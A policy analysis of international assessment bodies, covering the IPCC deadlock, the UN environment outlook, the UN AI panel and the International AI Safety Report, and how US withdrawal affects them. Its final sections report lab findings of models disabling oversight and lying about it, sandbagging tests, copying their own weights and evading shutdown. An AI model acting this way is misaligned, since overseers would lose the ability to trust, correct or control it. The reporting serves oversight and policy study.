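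Skea suspended the session without agreement on a timetable or a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa talks lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of the later dates. When the Panel resumed online in December, it agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and postponed the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, who called this announcement "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

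| Session | United States | Timetable | What governments did agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, January 2024 | Attended | Not agreed | Which reports to write |
| Sofia, July 2024 | Attended | Not agreed | Outlines of two smaller reports |
| Hangzhou, February 2025 | Absent | Not agreed | Outlines of the three main reports |
| Lima, October 2025 | Absent | Not agreed | Outline of a report on carbon removal; work for 2026 |
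| Bangkok, March 2026 | Under orders to stay away | Not agreed | To review the Panel's procedures at a later session |
| Addis Ababa, October 2026 | Under orders to stay away | Not agreed | Four options for the timetable |
| Online, December 2026 | Under orders to stay away | Deferred to March 2027 | A partial budget for 2027 |

The countries that want more time have some good arguments. Governments with few climate officials struggle to review several long drafts in quick succession, and scientists in poorer countries need time to publish research that the reports can cite. India also pointed out that the IPCC's cycle takes about seven years while the stocktake happens every five, so even if a report were rushed out for 2028, the next one would not be ready for 2033.

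But many of the countries with the least capacity prefer the earlier dates. The small island states and the group of least developed countries both pushed for 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*), although individual African governments have taken both sides. Hungary said in Bangkok that a later deadline does not by itself make the process more inclusive.

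Skea warned in April 2026 that the Panel could publish the reports by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on the dates by the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a delay already have one. Because the Panel decides by consensus, any one government can delay a report by withholding its agreement.

### China's part

Accounts of China's role differ in emphasis. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* lists the Chinese hosts among those who pushed for a longer deadline in Hangzhou. In the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record of the plenary debate, China only asked how the IPCC would fit its work to future five-year stocktakes. In Bangkok, Chinese delegates said that informing the stocktake was not the Panel's only important purpose. Basu names China among the countries that resisted the 2028 schedule. Together, these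 accounts suggest that China favoured delay but left most of the arguing to India and Saudi Arabia.

China's motive is harder to establish. PINA, a Pacific news service, carried the claim that China and some other richer developing countries want to keep the reports out of the stocktake because the findings would add to pressure on them to cut emissions. This is plausible for China, the world's largest emitter, but the session records do not prove it.

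China was much more outspoken about what the reports should contain. When the mitigation group negotiated its outline in Hangzhou, Chinese delegates argued that evaluating a country's policies involves value judgements and so is not science. New Zealand replied that assessing policies does not mean prescribing them. China joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Nigeria in opposing a reference to national climate plans, and the group replaced it with vaguer wording about "current policies and projections". China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and India also objected to the words "national and subnational" in the title of the policy chapter, calling them "intrusive". The final title is "Policies and governance and international cooperation".

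China and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete a whole chapter on how different sectors of the economy interact, but the chapter stayed in. Chinese delegates also suggested compromises, and at the end they praised the agreed outline as a milestone for multilateral work. China seems to want the IPCC to exist but to stay out of its domestic affairs. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a Hungarian vice-chair of the IPCC, warned that losing the ability to discuss policies for particular sectors would be "a major step backwards in our 30-year history".

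### Whether the absence made agreement easier

The dispute over the timetable began before the American departure. Governments failed to agree on a timetable twice in 2024, when the Biden administration's delegates were still attending. The Panel had first considered the mismatch between its assessments and the stocktakes in 2017, and the task group it set up to examine the problem ended in deadlock.

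The US absence did not help to end the dispute in the IPCC either. Over four in-person sessions and one online meeting since American delegates stopped coming, the countries on each side have barely changed their positions. That record gives little support to the hope, held by some opponents of Trump, that the UN's climate negotiations would run more smoothly without his officials.

Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the United States had often acted as a broker in UN climate talks and that its absence might make agreement more difficult. She was talking about the climate convention, but the IPCC also needs countries that can mediate between the two camps. Brazil, Canada, Ireland and Singapore have all tried. An American delegation with Biden's instructions might have helped them, though it had no success in 2024. Judging by what American officials did to another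 UN report in 2025, a delegation with Trump's instructions would probably have sided with Saudi Arabia on anything involving fossil fuels.

### Objection to the Global Environment Outlook

The UN Environment Programme has published its Global Environment Outlook since 1997. The seventh edition, about 1,240 pages long, is the work of 287 scientists from 82 countries. Like an IPCC report, the Outlook normally comes with a summary for policymakers that governments negotiate line by line. Governments must approve the summary by consensus, according to *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, an AFP article published by eNCA.

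Governments met for five days in late October 2025 but failed to approve the summary of the UN's Global Environment Outlook. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. The United States had not attended the earlier meetings, according to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times and the Guardian. It then opposed the scientists' conclusions, as did Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran. The scientists would not change their findings, so for the first time the Outlook came out without a government-approved summary. Britain complained about attempts to divert the process in a statement on behalf of 28 other countries.

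Saudi Arabia also objected to the summary and could have blocked it alone under the consensus rule. Nothing suggests that it would have given way if the United States had not attended. But the American objection put the world's largest economy on the same side, which made the other objectors less isolated and a late compromise less likely.

The scientists kept their text, but the report's official standing suffered. The Programme published the full report on 9 December 2025, with an executive summary and a set of key messages that governments had not approved. The Programme's head, Inger Andersen, called the outcome regrettable but said that nobody could question the report's integrity. The UN Environment Assembly, in which governments set the Programme's course, was meeting in Nairobi that week. Delegates could not agree on how to reflect the Outlook in their decisions, as SDG Knowledge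 Hub reported, and they left it out of their decision on the Programme's medium-term strategy.

So far, objection has done more harm to joint findings than absence. The IPCC lost its largest donor and part of its staff, but it can still produce a summary for the remaining governments to approve. The Outlook had its money and its authors, yet lost the one text that governments would have endorsed together. Objecting took the United States little effort, since it had skipped the meetings where other countries worked on the report. It could do the same at the IPCC, whose meetings it can still attend, although IPCC rules allow a chair to record a dissent and move on.

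A government can also apply pressure outside formal meetings. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened countries and individual negotiators with tariffs and visa restrictions if they backed a plan to cut shipping emissions at the International Maritime Organization, a UN body to which the United States still belongs. Governments then postponed the plan for lack of consensus. That vote concerned regulation, and there is no sign that the administration has made similar threats over a scientific summary, but such threats could influence an approval session even if the United States did not attend.

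### Replacing the shared assessment at home

Congress requires the US government to publish a National Climate Assessment every few years, and its authors have traditionally drawn on IPCC reports. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the hundreds of scientists working on the next edition. By January 2026 it had invited several people who reject mainstream climate science to write it instead, according to E&E News.

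In July 2025 the Energy Department published its own climate report. E&E News describes it as widely discredited by scientists and groups it with the administration's other misinformation on climate change.

With these two steps the administration left a process it disliked and gave American officials a rival description of the problem to quote. Robert Kopp of Rutgers University, a lead author of the IPCC's last assessment, said the country was "removing itself from the evidence base" that all other nations agree on. He added that this might not matter much, since the administration would not negotiate about climate anyway.

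His last point is less reassuring when applied to AI. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, so a shared description of those risks would be immediately useful.

### What could carry over to AI

Several of the larger effects people expect from the American exit have not happened yet. Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, hopes that American hostility will make other countries support the Panel more strongly. South Korea's pledge fits this hope, but the long decline in voluntary contributions does not. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council fears that countries reluctant to act on climate will use a long American absence as an excuse. Joanna Depledge, the Cambridge researcher, expects China and other producers of renewable energy to become more dominant. In the IPCC, at least, China did not need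 to take the lead, because it got much of what it wanted by joining coalitions that others led.

Lost US funding and nominations would be the easiest losses for an AI assessment to replace. The US financial contribution to the IPCC was small enough that any of several governments or foundations could replace it. Universities could nominate American AI researchers, as the Academic Alliance did with climate scientists.

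Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. Federal climate scientists withdrew when their employer turned against the IPCC. Company researchers might likewise withdraw from AI assessments if their employers feared angering the administration, though this is a guess by analogy.

Delay would do more damage to an AI assessment than to a climate one. The ten months between the earliest and latest dates for the IPCC's mitigation report make little difference to the physics of the atmosphere. At the rate of AI progress that the UN AI panel cites, the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete would double about one and a half to two and a half times in ten months. If governments deadlocked over an AI assessment's timetable for three years, as they have at the IPCC, the assessment would have to be rewritten before approval. Other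 governments caused the IPCC deadlock without American help, so American participation would not protect an AI assessment from a similar one.

The climate precedent is least reassuring on data. Outsiders can estimate American carbon dioxide emissions from fuel production and sales figures, and from atmospheric measurements that any country can take. For most evidence about loss of control of AI, such as how an unreleased model behaved in a safety test or what happened when engineers tried to stop it, the company that ran the test may hold the only record, and foreign institutes cannot reconstruct the result from public statistics.

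A US seat on an assessment body would not automatically give the body access to these records, because the US government does not own them. But the government has more power than any other to ask American companies for them, and the companies would find it easier to refuse a panel their own government had rejected. The IPCC could lose official figures from the US, the second-largest emitter, and still estimate what was missing. Without access to the leading American developers, however, experts assessing AI would have to judge the most capable systems mainly from what those companies chose to publish.

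## The UN scientific panel on AI and the US vote against it

In October 2025 the United States refused to approve a summary it disliked, that of the Global Environment Outlook. It cannot do this to the UN's scientific panel on AI, because the panel's experts publish their text without needing governments to approve it. The United States therefore opposed the panel earlier, when its 40 members were being appointed. It called a vote on the appointments in the General Assembly in February 2026 and lost by 117 to 2.

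### What the General Assembly set up

Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. They settled the details eleven months later in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year and can add thematic briefs. Military AI is outside its remit, so its findings on loss of control cannot cover weapons or the models that armed forces run.

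The panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created as an annual UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups.

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had to publish criteria, invite applications and propose 40 members to the Assembly. He had to give "due consideration" to government nominees, but he could choose others. At most two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

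Governments have little control over what the panel's members write once the Assembly has appointed them. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". At the briefing on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the first report came out, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), asked in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* that the panel's work stay "firmly anchored in the mandate" that governments had agreed, but the panel did not have to follow this advice.

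Governments have more power over whether the panel survives. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at the 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. UN offices support it from their existing resources, and in the first report the panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, for donations. The United States is not among the donors, so it has no contribution to cut off as it did at the IPCC.

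### The argument over government influence

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the main split was over how much influence governments should have on the panel. His side wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, through which they could guide its administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries, he writes, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same disagreement as one between governments that stressed sovereignty and Western states that wanted an independent, merit-based process.

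The Western states got most of what they wanted, while the other side mainly got "due consideration" for governments' nominees and the twice-yearly briefings. The later American complaint about political influence is rather odd, since America's allies had pushed for a design that keeps governments away from the text.

Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies and from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for donors and for a role in AI. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, so they asked for support from across the UN system. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, but the staff who help with drafting come from the United Nations University and answer to the panel on substance.

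Governments set almost no working rules for the panel. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making, and the preparation and approval of reports. Resolution 79/325 created no plenary for the AI panel and did not say who should write its rules. Oweke attributes this to expediency, because governments could not agree on anything more detailed. On the day of the appointments, the British representative urged the members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided.

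### From silence to a recorded vote

The United States did not oppose the panel when the UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025. The resolution passed without a vote, according to the Assembly's library. The official summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports statements on the panel from the developing countries' bloc and the European Union, but none from the United States. American delegates did object to another item that morning. They called a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

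Four weeks later the United States took a much harder position. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue.

CSIS attributes the opposition to the administration's belief that international governance slows innovation and gives China influence, and to its scepticism about large-scale risks from AI. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". These reasons would have justified opposing the panel at any time, so they do not explain why American delegates let the resolution pass in August 2025, a month after the administration had set out its complaints about international bodies in its AI Action Plan. Any explanation of the timing is therefore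 partly a guess. The delegates may have thought in August that a panel with no members, rules or budget was not worth opposing. By February 2026 there was a list of names to vote against, and President Trump had ordered the withdrawal from 66 international bodies.

The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American representative asked for a recorded vote and registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

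Ukraine abstained because it objected to one panel member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Its objection was unrelated to the American argument, and it also joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel. Uruguay and Mexico said they regretted that anyone had called a vote.

### The charge of overreach

Lauren Lovelace, the American counsellor who spoke, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, she also said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and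 refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She complained, too, about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

The complaint about regulation misdescribes the panel. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), states that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The panel summarises research, as UN-sponsored bodies on climate change and atomic radiation have done for decades.

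The complaint is easier to defend as a criticism of the Global Dialogue, which Lovelace attacked in the same speech. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), from the digital policy project CADE, traces how the resolution changed in negotiation. A June 2025 draft anticipated a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which the July draft replaced with a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These understandings would not be binding, and the United States could refuse to join them, but the drafts offer some evidence for officials who expect scientific assessments to lead to rules.

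Guterres gave a reasonable but incomplete answer about how the members were selected. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, he said that the UN had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. The G77, the bloc of developing countries, had also insisted on a transparent, merit-based process, and it welcomed his list in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). But an open call shows only that anyone could apply, not why these 40 people were better than the other candidates.

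The fear of authoritarian influence is harder to assess. Two of the 40 members come from China (Song Haitao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Wang Jian, a cloud computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering), and one, Neznamov, comes from Russia. Like every member, they have promised not to take instructions from any government. An American official could fairly reply that such a promise means little from someone whose career depends on the state.

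The best evidence is the panel's first report, which covers the subject Lovelace raised and warns that AI has expanded the capacity for "population-scale monitoring and societal control". It also cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media, and warns that concentrated AI power "could enable authoritarian capture". These passages do not name China or Russia, but if panel members from those countries tried to keep the subject out of the report, they failed.

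### What the panel wrote about control

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. The report covers seven fields, including health, jobs, human rights and child safety. Only a few paragraphs deal with loss of control. The table quotes the panel on control and deception.

| Subject | The panel's words | How firm |
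|---|---|---|
| Methods of control, in the executive summary | "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" | Stated as fact |
| Methods of control, in the chapter on governance | Such methods "remain underdeveloped" | Stated as fact, but weaker |
| Obedience | "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" | Stated as fact |
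| Shutdown | Researchers have seen systems "violate their safety instructions to avoid being shut down" | Stated as fact, for laboratory settings |
| Deception | "AI models are capable of active deception" | Stated as fact |
| Safety tests | Models "may understand when they are being tested" | Possibility |
| Consequences | The gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Possibility |

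The panel uses "deception" to mean that a system systematically misleads people or other AI agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. Deception matters for loss of control because people rely on tests to decide whether a system is safe to release. A model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous skills, so that the tester concludes it lacks them. The panel wrote that existing oversight does not reliably catch this, and that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act.

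The panel discusses two ways to assess a model beyond its test answers. Researchers can read the reasoning steps that a model writes before it replies, but this helps only if the model actually used those steps. They can also train a second program to estimate from the model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access, and companies often don't. According to the panel, government experts mainly see "the testing data that developers choose to share".

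The panel is also concerned that AI now helps to build AI. It cites a report that developers use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the panel believes faster progress makes people more likely to lose control of systems that might eventually outsmart them.

It is hard to tell how confident the panel is in these findings. IPCC reports grade the confidence of their main findings, using terms such as "medium confidence" or "high confidence". The AI panel used no such scale, so readers have to judge from its wording, which is not always consistent. A government could accept that control methods are "underdeveloped", as they are for most young technologies, while denying that reliable ones are "lacking".

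The evidence behind the sentences is also uneven. The panel supports its sentence on lying and cheating to avoid shutdown with a 2024 survey by Park and colleagues that draws its examples from much older models. The paragraph on loss of control cites no study at all. A hostile delegation at an IPCC-style approval session would immediately challenge that paragraph, and the authors would struggle to defend it with the report's own references. Better evidence may well exist, but the panel wrote its report in about three months.

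At the end of the report, the panel lists examples of questions on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include the effects of AI on jobs and how much AI would help someone create a pandemic. Loss of control is not on the list, which may mean the members felt surer about it. This is weak evidence, since the list is not meant to be complete.

The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" in which nobody has to endorse every point. They call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

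### What the co-chairs added

In the press release, Bengio warned that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI. The report does not contain that warning, but the panel did write that there are no guarantees AI agents will obey instructions and, separately, that poor risk management may lead to catastrophe. Bengio combined these two points into a stronger claim, for which the other 39 members are not responsible.

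Ressa's remarks were more political. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes her saying that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". In the same press release, Guterres urged leaders to act together without delay. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page also goes a little further than the report itself. On the web page, the central warning is that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities, while in the report the panel wrote only that AI development is already outpacing the capacity to manage its risks.

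These differences matter to anyone who uses the panel's work in a negotiation. If a diplomat attributes a quote from Bengio to the panel, an opponent can find that the sentence isn't in the report and use the mistake to dismiss the rest.

The co-chairs refused to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence, but the text does not always keep to that rule. The panel called AI agents a change that "demands action" and described a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". Neither phrase strictly prescribes a policy, but recommending the UN as a venue gives some help to critics who accuse the UN of seeking power over AI.

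### Who checks the panel's independence

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown that it was independent of industry or governments. They pointed out that the panel named its donors without giving the amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. It also did not explain how it decides what to write when members disagree, although Britain had asked it to in February. The researchers stressed that none of this is evidence of capture.

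Part of their criticism was that it was unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports as they filter IPCC summaries. But Resolution 79/325 contains no approval step, and the members state that they had "full discretion" over the content. Governments can still influence the panel more subtly, because they appoint the members and will decide whether to renew its mandate.

The criticism about conflicts of interest is stronger. The resolution requires candidates to disclose all such conflicts when nominated and, if appointed, to keep doing so. Donations must be public, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, so outsiders cannot check them.

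This matters most for members who work in the industry. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. These four members have an obvious conflict of interest when the panel considers whether companies' safety tests are trustworthy. But a panel without them would know less about how developers build and test the most capable models. The two American nationals are academics, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado.

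The panel's main safeguard is that members promise not to take instructions from anyone, including their employers. In its report, the panel criticised the industry quite sharply, writing that companies largely design the tests used to evaluate them and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The four members evidently did not prevent this criticism, though nobody outside the panel can know whether they softened it.

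Tucker and colleagues also argued that the panel put catastrophic risk from the most advanced models ahead of the harms that existing systems already cause, and that this matches the research interests of its most prominent members. The report does spend many pages on deepfakes, chatbots, discrimination and neglected languages, but the critics are right that the panel never explained how it ranked its subjects. They also noted that the panel faults developers for testing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

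Their remedies include a published method for reaching conclusions, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding and a clear separation from the UN's digital technology office. They also want the panel to grade its confidence and print competing views where members disagree. Printing those views would give any government that dislikes a finding a respectable expert to quote, a drawback they do not discuss. The panel should probably print them anyway, since a government that suspects hidden disagreement can dismiss the whole report.

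Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts, but the public cannot get comparable information about the panel's members.

### Geneva and Bridgetown

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states. The United States had voted against the panel and condemned the Dialogue five months earlier, and it took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The European Union, by contrast, stressed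 the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline.

China made its main request of the panel at the February meeting, when its representative asked the members to treat capacity-building, or helping poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue". In the week of the Dialogue, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative at a neighbouring UN summit in Geneva to pool the world's methods of testing AI models. The initiative bears more directly on safety than capacity-building does, although countries could use the same tests and still disagree about what the results mean.

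Other governments shared China's priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the Dialogue's organisers received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The meeting also mattered to many governments because it included them. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

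Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but they can still influence which subjects it covers, and the panel appears to have considered their wishes when choosing a subject for the brief it released on 22 November. In its July report, it had named several likely subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. The November brief was about capacity-building, which was not among them. The panel may simply have judged capacity-building important, as its July report suggests.

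The brief came out the day before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), published three days before the meeting, said that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that the organisers also expected Chinese experts. Governments were not going to negotiate any text, so both countries could easily attend without having to accept anything.

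At the close of the summit, Guterres called on governments to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, had earlier described the idea as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, rather than a treaty or regulation.

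The US government is unlikely to be reassured by this. Gill's description fits a voluntary guide, but independent oversight of advanced models would extend to American companies, and Lovelace had objected in February to far less. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for such oversight.

### What a vote for the panel commits a government to

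The 117 governments that voted for the panel in February approved its list of members before it had met and almost five months before it published any findings. Any of them can therefore reject everything the panel wrote about loss of control without contradicting its vote.

The United States let the panel's terms of reference pass in August 2025 but voted against appointing its members in February 2026. Neither decision was about a scientific finding, so American officials could publicly agree with the panel that reliable methods for controlling AI are lacking while still objecting to the UN's role.

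Governments could make one of the panel's findings a joint finding by passing a General Assembly resolution that quotes and welcomes it. They could also include a finding in the common understandings they are due to discuss around the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, although those are supposed to cover governance priorities, not scientific facts. Either text would have to specify the finding it endorses, because general praise for the panel's work would let each government decide later which parts it had meant.

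The same applies to China. It voted for the panel, and its state news agency printed Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm in full. But Beijing never agreed to the panel's sentence on control, and a Chinese negotiator who disliked the sentence could point that out.

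## The International AI Safety Report and the loss of US backing

The United States objected to the UN's AI panel in a recorded vote, but it withdrew its backing from the International AI Safety Report much more quietly. The second report, by Yoshua Bengio and others, came out on 3 February 2026, nine days before that vote. The same countries backed it as a year earlier, except for the United States.

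### From Bletchley to the 2026 edition

In November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which both the United States and China attended. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed there to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI through an independent report, which Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, compared the plan to climate policy, where a shared understanding of the science was an important first step toward collective action.

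Bengio's team published an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* in May 2024 and the first full edition (Bengio, 2025) in January 2025. The team issued two short updates that October and November, and then the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). No newer edition or update had appeared by early December 2026, and a paper from November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), still cites the second edition.

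### The chair's last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair decides the scope, picks the writers and settles the final wording. The advisory panel of nominees meets at least twice during the work and comments on drafts. The chair and secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement, and the chair decides if they fail. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote or appendix. A dissatisfied government can get no more than this, whereas an IPCC member can refuse to agree until the wording changes.

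For the 2026 edition, 33 writers drafted the text under Bengio, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society, and the writers used their comments "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only".

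No government had a veto over the content of the 2025 edition, but the UK government goes too far in claiming that no government or industry influenced it. Government nominees and companies both commented on the drafts. Britain also provides the secretariat, which under the 2024 rules advises the chair on choosing writers and coordinates edits after the panel has commented.

### What a country's backing consists of

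Officials have described the role of governments in different terms. The UK government called the 2025 edition "mandated by" more than 30 countries, including China and the United States. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair, described the 2026 edition as "backed by" its advisory panel.

In practice, a country backs an edition by nominating someone to the panel and appearing in the published list of nominating countries. Its nominee can comment on drafts. According to the list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, panel members will also "share and promote" the findings in their own countries.

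The rules do not require a government to do anything else, such as accept a finding, adopt a policy or hand over information about its companies' models. Many nominees do not work for the government that chose them. Japan's nominee, for example, is a Sony executive, and his comments on a draft are hardly statements of Japanese policy.

The disclaimers confirm that backing the report commits a government to little. In the 2025 edition, Bengio states that the text does not represent the views of any government that supported its development. The 2026 edition changes this to "does not necessarily represent", so some governments may agree with the text, but the disclaimer does not identify them. It also applies to Bengio's own views, although he has the final say over every sentence.

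### The two editions compared

The 2025 panel had nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries and the same three organisations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), on Bengio's website, gives the same number. The report itself refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct, since the total is 32, but readers have to go through the list to notice that a country has left.

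The Biden administration backed the 2025 edition, which was finished on 5 December 2024, more than six weeks before Trump took office. The US nominee to the panel was Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department. In July 2025, under Trump, the British list of panel members still included an American nominee, the Commerce Department lawyer Abby Warren. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) still counted 30 countries. The United States therefore probably dropped out between that November and the following February, unless the team had not revised its description of the panel.

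| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a nominee | 30 | 29 |
| American nominee | Saif M. Khan, Commerce Department | None |
| Chinese nominee | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | China is listed, without a name |
| Meaning of loss of control | AI operates outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" |
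| Conditions for it | AI has the necessary capabilities and uses them against human control | The same, and people deploy the AI where it has the opportunity |
| Systems at the time | Not capable of it | Not capable of it, but improving in relevant areas |
| Expert opinion | Ranges from implausible to likely | Ranges from implausible to likely enough to deserve attention |
| Recent evidence | "Modest" advances in relevant capabilities | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them |

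Yi Zeng was still China's nominee in the British list of July 2025.

In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". Experts still disagreed two years later, though more experiments had been done by then. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. In at least one study, researchers gave a model access to what they said were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and the model copied them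 to new servers.

Researchers had set up all these situations. The report stresses that models showing such behaviour usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and that nobody has seen them combine the necessary skills over a long period in the real world. A model would have to rent computing power to spread on its own, but AI agents at the time lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent it.

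These judgements are now a year old because they are based on evidence published before December 2025. Even at the slower pace of progress that the UN panel cites, AI agents would now handle software tasks more than three times as long as they could then.

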